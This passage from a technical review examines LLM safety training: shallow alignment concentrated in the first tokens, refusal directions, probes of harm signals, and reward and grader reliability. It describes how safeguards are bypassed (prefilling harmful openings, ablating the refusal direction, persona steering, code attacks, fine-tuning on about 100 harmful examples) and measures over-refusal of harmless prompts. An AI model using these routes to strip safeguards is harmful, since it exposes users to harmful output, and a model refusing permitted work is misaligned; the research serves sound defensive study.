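| DPO, preference pairs only | 37.2 | 78.9 |
| BCO, preference pairs only | 14.3 | 45.0 |
| Best hybrid | 0.0 | 4.8 |

GRPO clearly did badly, but the evidence that it made the models refuse indiscriminately is weak. The evidence is one pair of prompts given to the 1.5B model, which refused both to generate fake credit card numbers and to explain how recycling reduces a carbon footprint. Haldar and colleagues did not measure an over-refusal rate. The 7B model can hardly have refused everything, because about two-thirds of the attacks on it succeeded.

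The reward model is not a sufficient explanation either. One version of the paper's own method, f-GRPO, learned from the same reward model without preference pairs and had attack success rates of only 1.5% and 17.0%, so how the algorithm used the rewards must also have mattered. Without an over-refusal rate, though, even those low figures could come from a model that refuses too readily.

### How well graders agree with people

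*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) compared two automatic graders with human annotators. One was GPT-4o, which had supplied the training rewards by separately scoring the reasoning, the answer, the consistency between them and helpfulness. It agreed with people on 90 to 94% of these scores, and Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance, ranged from 0.78 to 0.87. The scores can take more than two values, so J cannot be calculated from them.

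Llama Guard evaluated the finished models with a yes-or-no verdict, so its J can be estimated. On answers from the model before training, it agreed with people 89.33% of the time, with a κ of 0.786. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad J = \frac{p_o - p_e}{2a(1-a)}$$

where a is the share of answers that people called harmful. The first formula gives a p_e of about 0.50, which means that either the people or Llama Guard must have called about half the answers harmful. Since they disagreed on only 11% of answers, a must lie between roughly 0.39 and 0.61. J is therefore between about 0.78 and 0.83.

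Llama Guard's agreement with human labels rose to 99.04% after the model was trained, but people had labelled every answer in the sample safe. The remaining disagreements were therefore false alarms, and the sample could not show whether training had led the model towards harmful answers that Llama Guard labels safe. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not rule out systematic bias. GPT-4o's scoring instructions also required an explicit refusal of unsafe requests and gave a stock apology as an example, so the reward partly favoured refusal wording by design.

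Agreement can be much lower on the answers where graders are most likely to fail. Lee and colleagues had two people label 200 answers from late in two of the Jev runs, including many on which the automatic judges disagreed. The annotators' κ was 0.21. Of the 60 answers that Jev confidently passed but Qwen3Guard flagged, 13.3% had a final human label of "harmful". Using one guard to check another can therefore greatly overstate how much harm the first one misses.

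Checking one guard against another can also understate the first guard's errors, because guards often make the same mistakes. On human-labelled test answers, Jev confidently rated 30 harmful ones as safe, and WildGuard missed 16 of those. In the sample of 200, Jev confidently passed ten answers that people had labelled harmful, and two more capable judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each caught only one of them. These ten may have been borderline cases, however, since the two annotators did not agree that any of them was harmful.

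## Whether safety training changes more than the first words of an answer

Shallow alignment is safety training that changes a model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of an answer. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *From Shallow to Deep*, take it as a sign that refusal comes from superficial patterns rather than an understanding of the user's intent. Whether the change really is shallow is a separate question from whether a shallow change implies shallow understanding.

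### Measuring the change token by token

The usual measure is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For a prompt x and an answer y, the divergence at token k is

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{trained}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

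where v runs over every possible next token, y_{<k} is the answer up to that point, and each π gives one model's probabilities. Suppose training raises the chance that an answer opens with a refusal from 1% to 99%. If "refusal" and "other" are the only two kinds of first token, D₁ is about 4.5. If the two models agree on everything after the first token, every later value is 0.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with their base models on 330 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer that another model had written. The chat models' predictions differed from the base models' much more on the first few tokens of these answers than on later ones. So once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model's predictions were close to the base model's.

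This comparison includes every difference between a chat model and its base, including the effects of training to follow instructions. Training for purposes other than safety can also change only a few tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined a Qwen model after reinforcement learning and found that, on competition mathematics, the probabilities barely changed at more than 83% of token positions under one training method and more than 98% under another. The safety results stand out because the changed tokens come at the start of the answer.

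### How far a refusal opening goes

Llama 2's chat model began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To see how much such words do by themselves, Qi and colleagues supplied refusal openings to the base models, which had no safety training, and let them continue. These are the percentages of harmful answers:

| Opening supplied | Llama 2 base | Gemma base |
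|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

In ordinary text, people who say they cannot help rarely go on to help, and the base models had already learned this pattern. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by promoting a few opening words and leaving the rest alone. In symbols, the probability of a harmful answer h is

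$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\; P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

If training pushes the first factor to zero, the harmful answer never appears, even if the second factor is still 1.

Anything that gets the model past its usual opening refusal can expose behaviour that safety training didn't change. When an answer already contained five harmful tokens, the Llama 2 chat model went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens it did so 57.0% of the time. Unusual sampling settings can have a similar effect, because they sometimes produce an opening that isn't a refusal. Later training can also remove the refusal. Six updates on harmful examples raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were again in the first few tokens.

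### Two remedies

The first remedy trains the model to recover after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model further on 256 harmful prompts. Half the time the target was an ordinary refusal, and half the time it was a refusal that began after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They also trained the model on ordinary instructions paired with its own earlier answers, which preserved the rest of its behaviour. Divergence from the base model rose on later tokens, and the rate of harmful continuations after five harmful tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. The training also helped against attacks it had not imitated. For example, the success rate of an attack that optimizes the prompt's wording fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one benchmark and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another.

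The second remedy protects the opening during later fine-tuning. It multiplies the usual update for each token by a weight

$$w_t = 2\sigma(\beta_t \Delta_t), \qquad \Delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t)$$

where σ is the logistic function, π_aligned is the model before fine-tuning and π_θ is the model as it changes. At the start the two models are the same, so Δ is 0 and the weight is 1. If fine-tuning makes a token ten times as likely, the weight falls to about 0.02 when β is 2, but only to 0.89 when β is 0.1. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that, so the opening resists change while the rest of the answer can adapt.

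After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 gave harmful answers 88.9% of the time with the ordinary loss and 4.6% with the protected loss. Harmless training data can also erode safety. Fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised the harmful rate to 23.4% with the ordinary loss, compared with 3.2% with the protected loss, which produced summaries that were nearly as good. The protected loss reduced Llama 2's performance more on school mathematics, where accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

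### Why later tokens learn little

An explanation followed in June 2026. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, start from autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a model that writes one token at a time to continue in the direction it has started. They assume that for every safety example and every ε above zero, there is a position t_c after which

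$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}) > 1 - \epsilon$$

Once a refusal or a harmful answer has begun, the base model already assigns nearly all of its probability to each next word.

When a model is almost certain of the next token, small changes to its parameters hardly affect its probabilities. The first proposition bounds the gradient of those probabilities by C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the model's raw scores respond to its parameters. The second applies this bound to supervised fine-tuning and to DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and concludes that the tokens before t_c supply most of the loss gradient. A theorem extends the result to many updates. If one update leaves the later tokens nearly as predictable as before, the next will barely change them either.

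Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the measurements support a weaker, "soft" form of their assumption. On 256 harmful instructions with both kinds of answer, two Llama base models became much more confident after the first few tokens, but their probabilities settled around 0.5 rather than near 1. With ε at 0.5, the bound is C, which rules nothing out. How much a model learns from a token depends on the error term 1 − p, which is still half its maximum at p = 0.5. The theorem also caps the learning rate, more tightly as the number of updates grows, so part of the result comes from limiting how far training can move the model at all.

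In an earlier paper, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation based on token position. They argue that early tokens receive a stronger training signal because they influence everything after them, while the signal for later tokens weakens over longer chains of dependence. On their account, safety training is therefore incomplete for the later part of an answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that divergence from the base model fell from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 later on.

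They treat "base-favored tokens", to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the trained model does, as a sign of unfinished learning. This sign is doubtful because when two distributions differ, each gives some tokens a higher probability than the other does, so even complete safety training would leave base-favored tokens. These tokens were more frequent at the start of answers, where training had changed the model most, and were mainly punctuation, formatting and common words.

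Penalizing these tokens during further training still cut harmful continuations from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen2.5-7B. But the penalty moves a model away from its base in many ways at once, so these reductions don't confirm the diagnosis.

Qi and colleagues' recovery examples help to separate the two explanations, distance from the start of the answer and predictability. The refusals in these examples began up to 100 tokens into a harmful answer, and 256 prompts were enough to teach them. This should have been hard if distance were the main obstacle, but easy if predictability were, because a refusal is a very surprising way to continue a harmful answer. Predictability therefore fits better, which implies that training is shallow largely because ordinary safety data never show an answer switching from harmful content to a refusal.

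It also implies that extending safety further from the start won't be enough, since an answer can turn harmful anywhere. Lyu and colleagues tested this by giving the Llama 2 chat model three kinds of extra training. The table shows how often it continued harmfully after 25 harmful tokens:

| Extra training | Harmful text at the start (%) | Harmful text after a refusal has begun (%) |
|---|---|---|
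| Ordinary refusals | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 3.8 | 18.4 |
| Recovery at any point in a refusal | 6.5 | 2.7 |

The last method compares 32 positions in each refusal and trains on the one where the model is most likely to continue with harmful content. When an answer began with 100 harmful tokens, both recovery methods failed about 21% of the time.

### One reward for the whole answer

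Lyu and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover reinforcement learning. At first sight a reward for the whole answer should reach deeper, because GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. But the basic update to a sampled token's raw score is proportional to

$$A\,(1 - p)$$

where A is the advantage and p is the token's current probability. If a refusal has an advantage of +0.58, as in a group of six refusals and two compliances, an opening token with a probability of 0.5 gets a push of 0.29. A later token with a probability of 0.99 gets about 0.006. Equal credit therefore still produces unequal learning.

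Another obstacle, which Qi and colleagues point out, is that reinforcement learning scores only the answers the model writes. Once a model nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never samples a harmful opening, so the reward cannot penalize what would have followed. A finer reward would not help unless training also had the model continue from harmful openings.

Zhou and colleagues do that in their March 2026 method, TSC-GRPO. For harmful prompts, the model starts from a context that already leans towards compliance, such as a partly written harmful answer, and samples a group of continuations. Some carry on and some turn back, which gives GRPO something to compare. The reward comes from a small network that reads the model's internal state. If s_t is the similarity between the state at token t and the harmful intent of the original request, the reward for the continuation is

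$$R = -\sum_t \max(0,\; s_t - \tau)$$

where a threshold τ of 0.2 worked best. With a constant similarity of 0.7, a continuation that stays harmful for 100 tokens loses 50 points, and one that turns back after 10 loses 5. A separate reward for general quality discourages empty answers.

The success rate of attacks that rely on a compliant opening fell from 27.1% to zero on Llama 2, and was also zero on three newer models. An attack that encrypts the request still succeeded about a quarter of the time on all four. The experiments don't show that the detailed penalty was necessary. Setting its weight to zero made the model much more vulnerable, but doing so removes the safety signal altogether. A yes-or-no reward for whether each continuation turned back would also have separated good continuations from bad ones. Comparing the two rewards would show how much of the gain came from the starting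 points alone.

Zhou and colleagues motivate the method with a probe trained on Llama 2's activity at the end of a prompt. The probe distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with over 98% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to about chance after the model began a compliant answer. They conclude that the model loses the information that the request is harmful, though that information may remain in a form this probe cannot read. Their reward relies on a second network meant to detect the request's intent deep into an answer, but by then the network can also use any harmful text already written.

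### Models that assess a request before they answer

If a model reasons first, its opening words are no longer the refusal. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the model write a line assessing the user's intent, then a decision, COMPLY or REFUSE, and then a reply. One version uses a coarse binary reward, which is 1 if the decision matches the conversation's known label and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise. Training used GRPO on equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, with each attack spread over several turns.

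The researchers compared the trained model with an untrained one given the same instructions. The models' predictions diverged beyond the first few tokens, across the positions where the assessment would come. The divergence peaked near where the decision would come and then faded. However, the scored text was an ordinary reply from the base model, without an assessment or a decision. The result therefore shows how much training changed predictions at those positions, not how it changed an actual assessment. The researchers also switched off the built-in reasoning of their Qwen3 model for this measurement, so the result does not show what happens in models with long hidden reasoning.

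Direct interventions on the decision are more informative. Fixing it as REFUSE made even the untrained models reply safely every time. Fixing it as COMPLY made the untrained models much less safe, but the trained ones mostly stayed safe, so training had changed more than the choice of label. The strength of this protection varied by model. When harmful text followed a decision to refuse, the trained Llama model gradually became less safe, while the trained Qwen3 model was only slightly safer than its untrained version.

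This deeper change did not make the model much better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. On the Llama model with the one-bit reward, average safety across five sets of attacks rose from 66.3% with the instructions alone to 90.4% after training, but refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones also rose, from 8.0% to 20.4%. If safe replies to attacks count as refusals, d′ rises only from about 1.8 to 2.1. This is a rough estimate because the attacks and the XSTest prompts differ in many ways, but it suggests that much of the safety gain came from a greater readiness to refuse.

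Visible reasoning about safety also does not guarantee that the reasoning guides the answer. Bach and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 384 harmful prompts, with a harmful opening to each answer already in place. Before they gave the model extra training, 136 of the 145 answers that discussed safety were still harmful. Afterwards, 85% of the answers that discussed safety were safe, but so were 82% of those that did not.

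### Whether safety survives later training

Developers often fine-tune a finished model for another purpose. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that a model easily loses its stock refusals in this process because it learns them as a narrow habit with little connection to the request. In their tests, half of the Llama 3 chat model's answers to harmful prompts began "I cannot provide information".

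Researchers trained a model to answer harmful prompts with a fixed refusal, with an unrelated fixed sentence, or with a response written for each prompt. The model learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 steps, even on new harmful prompts, so a stock refusal is as easy to learn as an arbitrary string. But this is little evidence of how the model decides when to refuse. The training mixture also contained ordinary instructions, so a model that produced the unrelated sentence only for harmful prompts would still have had to recognize them.

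In the main experiment, base models trained on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, then on 10,000 more ordinary instructions. The researchers' own method, NEST, uses responses that a chat model wrote after a prompt to analyse why each request was harmful. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers before and after the second round of training:

| Model | Fixed refusals | Chat model's usual responses | NEST |
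|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 → 74.8 | 46.5 → 63.8 | 28.8 → 58.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9 → 86.5 | 18.3 → 73.2 | 10.5 → 70.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9 → 79.8 | 37.7 → 68.7 | 35.1 → 60.6 |

NEST finished safest on every model, but most of the answers were harmful by then. Its advantage is also partly that it started with a lower harmful rate. NEST slowed the increase on Llama, where the harmful rate rose by 26 points compared with 38 for fixed refusals, but not on Qwen, where it rose by 30 points compared with 26.

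Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues expected safety to last longer when the original model found the training responses less surprising. The correlation was moderate within each model, at 0.49 to 0.67, but only 0.28 across all of them. They also found that models trained with Qi and colleagues' recovery examples gave more harmful answers after the second round than models trained without them in eight of nine comparisons. Qi and colleagues started from a chat model that already refused reliably, whereas these were base models, which may have learned some of the harmful text along with the recovery.

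All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning or DPO. A binary reward might make the problem worse, since Rad and colleagues' equations predict that the most common kind of refusal will crowd out the others, but none of the experiments tested this.

### Whether a one-word decision can be a judgement

A pharmacist can look at a prescription for two drugs that interact dangerously and say "no". The length of that answer doesn't show how much knowledge went into it. A language model likewise processes the whole prompt before it produces its first token, so it can finish assessing the request before it starts to answer.

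KL divergence at each token does not show whether a model has learned to refuse alarming words or to refuse requests that would cause harm. Suppose one model has learned the first and another the second. On "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?", training raises both models' chance of opening with a refusal from 1% to 99%. Both have a divergence of about 4.5 at the first token (D₁) and zero at every later token. They differ on "How do I kill a Python process?", which only the first model refuses.

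A model whose training changes more than the first words of an answer may still be following a simple rule. For example, it might begin a stock refusal whenever the last few words of its answer look alarming, and this rule would pass many tests of whether a model can recover after starting a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues checked that their deeper model still handled ordinary instructions, where its win rate against an older model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. But ordinary instructions seldom contain alarming words, so this check would rarely reveal such a rule. AlphaAlign's count of words such as "illegal" has a similar limit. On XSTest, the NEST model with more thoughtful responses refused both harmless and harmful prompts at rates comparable to the model with fixed refusals.

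How far into an answer safety training reaches matters for whether a model's knowledge of harm still controls its behaviour after the answer has gone wrong. A model that fails to recover may still know that the content is harmful, since the failure shows only that this knowledge isn't controlling its behaviour at that point. The same caution applies to the "refusal cliff" in reasoning models, where an internal signal to refuse drops just before the answer.

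Ma and colleagues removed parts of their format in experiments that give the best hint of how a short decision and an assessment work together. Without the decision line, the Llama model became less safe on every set of attacks. Without the assessment line, its safety fell much less, but it refused more harmless requests. The one-word decision provided most of the protection, and the assessment helped the model apply it to the right requests.

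## Whether models represent harm separately from refusal

A model can answer a harmful request even though it represents the request internally as harmful. It can also refuse a harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one, even though it represents the prompt as harmless. If models do represent harm in this way, a yes-or-no reward may only have to connect that representation to refusal, as the elicitation view holds. But the apparent representation of harm may instead track alarming words or a certain kind of phrasing, and a reward that connected refusal to those features would produce the failures the surface view describes.

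### Reading a signal and changing it

For every token in a prompt, a language model computes a long list of numbers at each of its layers. This list is the token's activation. A probe takes one activation, h, and estimates the probability of a label:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples, and the logistic function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

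Another method needs only averages. If H is a set of harmful prompts and S a set of harmless ones, the difference-in-means direction is

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} h(x)$$

The vector r points from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one. If activations had only two numbers, and the harmful average were (5, 2) and the harmless average (1, 2), r would be (4, 0) because the averages differ only in the first number.

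An accurate probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. If every harmful prompt in an experiment were shorter than every harmless one, a probe could score perfectly using length alone, even if length had no effect on the model's answers.

Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by changing its activations while it runs. They either add the direction r to the activations, which is called steering, or remove the part of each activation that lies along r. If the answers change, the direction affects behaviour, but this doesn't show what the direction represents. A direction that causes refusals could represent "this request is harmful" or merely "start with an apology".

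### One refusal direction, or several

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) report the best-known intervention of this kind in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which covers 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they compared activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at the chat markers that follow the user's text, and chose the most effective direction. Removing it stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

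The model may have given that answer because the direction made it represent yoga as harmful, or because the direction made it refuse and refusals usually cite danger. The method cannot separate these explanations. The models refused nearly all the harmful prompts and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so the difference between the averages reflects both harm and refusal.

Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, questions too incomplete to answer, and tasks beyond the model's abilities. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to 0.

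Yet adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together until both were close to their maximum. Steering mostly changed how readily the models refused, not how well they distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. The directions differed more in the style of refusal they produced, such as citing a policy or asking for missing details. Removing the direction for safety refusals nearly eliminated those refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the requests that were unclear or beyond their abilities.

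### Two signals at two points in the prompt

To separate harm from refusal, researchers need prompts on which the two come apart. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used the model's mistakes, which are harmful prompts that it answers and harmless prompts that it refuses. They read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the closing chat markers. At both points they located the cluster of correctly refused harmful prompts and the cluster of correctly answered harmless ones, then checked which cluster the mistakes were closer to:

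| Mistake | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt, answered | harmful | answered |
| Harmless prompt, refused | harmless | refused |

At the end of the instruction, activations group by harm. A few tokens later, they group by what the model is about to do.

The researchers chose these two points because models refused harmful instructions much less often when the closing markers were missing. This effect may explain part of the format gap Liu and colleagues measured. Without the markers, a model may still represent the harm but lack the tokens at which it normally prepares a refusal. Neither study tested this explanation on the other's models.

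The harmfulness direction comes from the clusters at the end of the instruction, and the refusal direction comes from those at the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues report that the two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction to a harmless prompt makes models refuse, so refusals alone cannot show how the two differ.

Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, instead of having it respond to the request. They told the model that a user wants to make a cake, and it had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

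The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement. The second is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not affect it, because "No" is also a refusal word. In the researchers' example of a request about a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". The direction may just make "No" more likely, which would hide any change in judgement. A commenter on the LessWrong post *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also questioned what counts as refusal in this test, and the reply described the effect as shallow, directly eliciting refusal words. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would test this better.

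The separation matters most for harmful requests that a model answers. Zhao and colleagues found that on some jailbreak prompts the refusal signal was weak while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. They used the harmfulness clusters as a detector and tested it on persuasive prompts that had led Qwen2 to comply. The detector caught 75% of them, while Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model, caught 17.8%. On such prompts, the model seems to represent the harm and to lack only the link from that representation to refusal.

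### Whether the harm signal distinguishes kinds of harm

A binary label merges all harmful requests, but a model's internal signal may not. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* tested this with prompt pairs matched in topic and sentence form. One prompt asks for a plan to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation, for example, and its partner asks for the same plan with heirloom tomatoes. The researchers made 100 pairs for each of 11 categories of harm, plus a mixed set. From each category's direction, v_c, they subtracted the part that lies along the general harm direction, which has the unit-length form v̂_g:

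$$\tilde{v}_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat{v}_g)\,\hat{v}_g$$

A category residual is the part of a category's direction that remains after removing its component along the general direction. If the general direction were (1, 0) and the category's direction were (3, 4), the residual would be (0, 4).

The researchers added the residuals to harmless instructions and repeated Zhao and colleagues' question about harm. The residuals for hate and violence and for adult content changed the most answers to "Certainly", while several others had little effect. The three models ranked the categories similarly by this effect, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. Their rankings by how often each residual caused refusals were less similar, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.80.

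The difference between effects on judgement and on refusal was clearest in Qwen2.5-7B. Its residual for hate and violence raised the share of "Certainly" answers by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of harmless instructions. Its residual for illegal activity raised "Certainly" answers by 5.1 points and made the model refuse 7.1%. A model can therefore represent differences between harms that a one-bit label does not record. But this experiment tested kinds of harm, not degrees, so it does not show whether the model would rank a weapon recipe as more harmful than an insult.

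### Tying harm to refusal during training

If some failures come from a weak link between the two signals, training could try to strengthen that link. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) first examined how attacks affect the signals in a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Attacks that gave the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal strong, while attacks that reworded the request did the reverse. When attacks hid the request in code, both signals were weak. For the persona and rewording attacks, both signals became strong once the model was writing the harmful answer, but by then it was already committed to answering.

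HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, fine-tunes the model to activate both directions on harmful prompts and neither on harmless ones. Let p_harm be the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction, and let p_ref be the equivalent for refusal after the instruction. With a margin m, the penalties are

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

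$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

Suppose m is 0.5 and a jailbreak prompt has a harm score of 0.6 and a refusal score of 0.1. The penalty is 0.4, all of it from the low refusal score. HARC applies the same kind of penalty to activations over the first 32 tokens of the answer. It also trains the model on written refusals and penalizes it for changing its answers to harmless prompts.

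The next table compares HARC with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same data. Attack success is averaged over four attacks, with the code-based attack also shown separately. Over-refusal is measured on XSTest.

| Model | Training | Attack success (%) | Code attack (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none added | 43.0 | 35.0 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | supervised fine-tuning | 15.7 | 45.5 | 23.9 |
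| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2 | 29.0 | 3.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | none added | 63.2 | 41.7 | 9.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | supervised fine-tuning | 25.7 | 50.5 | 33.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3 | 34.0 | 2.6 |

If we again count failed attacks as refusals, a rough estimate of Llama's d′ rises from 1.4 to 1.7 with supervised fine-tuning and to 3.1 with HARC. HARC therefore did not just make the model more likely to refuse.

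HARC labels each training prompt only as harmful or harmless, so its labels are as coarse as those behind a binary reward. The same labels produced very different models depending on whether they shaped only the answer or also the internal signals. Some of the difference may come from HARC's penalty for changing harmless answers, which the supervised baseline lacked. A similar penalty in Chen and colleagues' Beacon reduced over-refusal nearly as much as a new reward did. However, over-refusal was higher when Chua and colleagues applied the coupling penalty to only the prompt or only the answer than when they applied it to both, so the coupling probably contributes too.

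The formula adds a separate penalty for each of the two scores, so it doesn't directly make refusal depend on harm. The harm and refusal directions still became more similar in the trained layers and the layers after them.

HARC can only strengthen a harm signal that already exists, so the code-based attack remained the hardest to stop. About 160 harmful examples in later fine-tuning were enough to undo HARC's effect.

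### The refusal cliff

In reasoning models, too, a signal may fail to affect the answer. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on 256 examples to predict refusal, then applied it at every token of a model's reasoning. In models that often gave harmful answers, the predicted probability of refusal rose during the reasoning and levelled off, in some cases near the values of safer models. It then dropped sharply over the few tokens that end the reasoning, just before the answer. Safer reasoning models showed little or no drop.

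The probe alone cannot show that the drop causes harmful answers, so Yin and colleagues measured how much each attention head (a component that carries information between tokens) raised or lowered the refusal score at the drop. A few heads lowered it strongly. Switching off 3% of the heads reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10%. Cutting the reasoning short also made the drop smaller and refusals more common.

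For a more practical repair, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the examples with the largest drops. Each example's score is

$$\text{MS} = I - I'$$

where I is the refusal score on the plateau and I′ is the score at the end. An example that falls from 0.9 to 0.2 scores 0.7 and takes priority over one that falls from 0.9 to 0.8. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1:

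| Training examples | JailbreakBench, 8B | JailbreakBench, 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B | WildJailbreak, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 31.2 | 19.0 | 38.0 |
| 700 with the largest drops | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 5,600 chosen by a guard model | 4.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| All 40,000 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Training on 700 examples works nearly as well as training on 40,000, which fits the idea that these models only needed to learn to act on what they already represented. But the comparison has no run with 700 random examples, and Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues found that a stock refusal is easy to learn from little data. The main results also don't include how often the models refuse harmless prompts, so the repaired models may simply refuse more.

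Refusal can also fail within the model's late layers. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards a compliant persona, and its refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. The steered model complied in about 42% of its answers, and most of the rest were incoherent or mixed. Adding the refusal direction in an early layer did not restore refusals, but adding it in two late layers brought the refusal rate back to 65.5%. Removing the persona direction in one late layer brought the refusal rate back to 96.8%, while removing a random direction had no effect. A probe that found a refusal signal in an early layer could therefore wrongly predict a refusal.

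### The objection that probes learn phrasing

All this work requires examples of harmful and harmless prompts, and the two sets usually come from different collections. A probe could learn to tell the collections apart without learning anything about harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes generally do this.

Researchers trained probes to detect harmful prompts from the last token's activation in seven chat models. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on new prompts from the same collections but fell sharply on other collections of harmful prompts. For a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 99.5% to 29.0% on one collection and 41.7% on another. Simple classifiers that counted words and word pairs, with no access to the model, reached 84 to 100% on the original collections, so high accuracy there does not require an understanding of harm.

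For a more controlled test, GPT-4o rewrote harmful prompts to remove the harm but keep the length and grammar. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct label for every cleaned prompt is harmless. These are the percentages that probes labelled correctly, after training with the general instruction set Alpaca as the harmless examples:

| Model | Source of prompts | Original harmful | Cleaned | Cleaned and rephrased |
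|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

The probes misclassified most of the cleaned prompts as harmful, with accuracy between 8 and 37% across all the collections tested. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, accuracy mostly recovered, although the prompts were just as harmless as before. The probes had therefore relied heavily on phrasing. They also reacted to trigger words, misclassifying 40 to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts as harmful. Using other layers or classifier types did not solve the problem.

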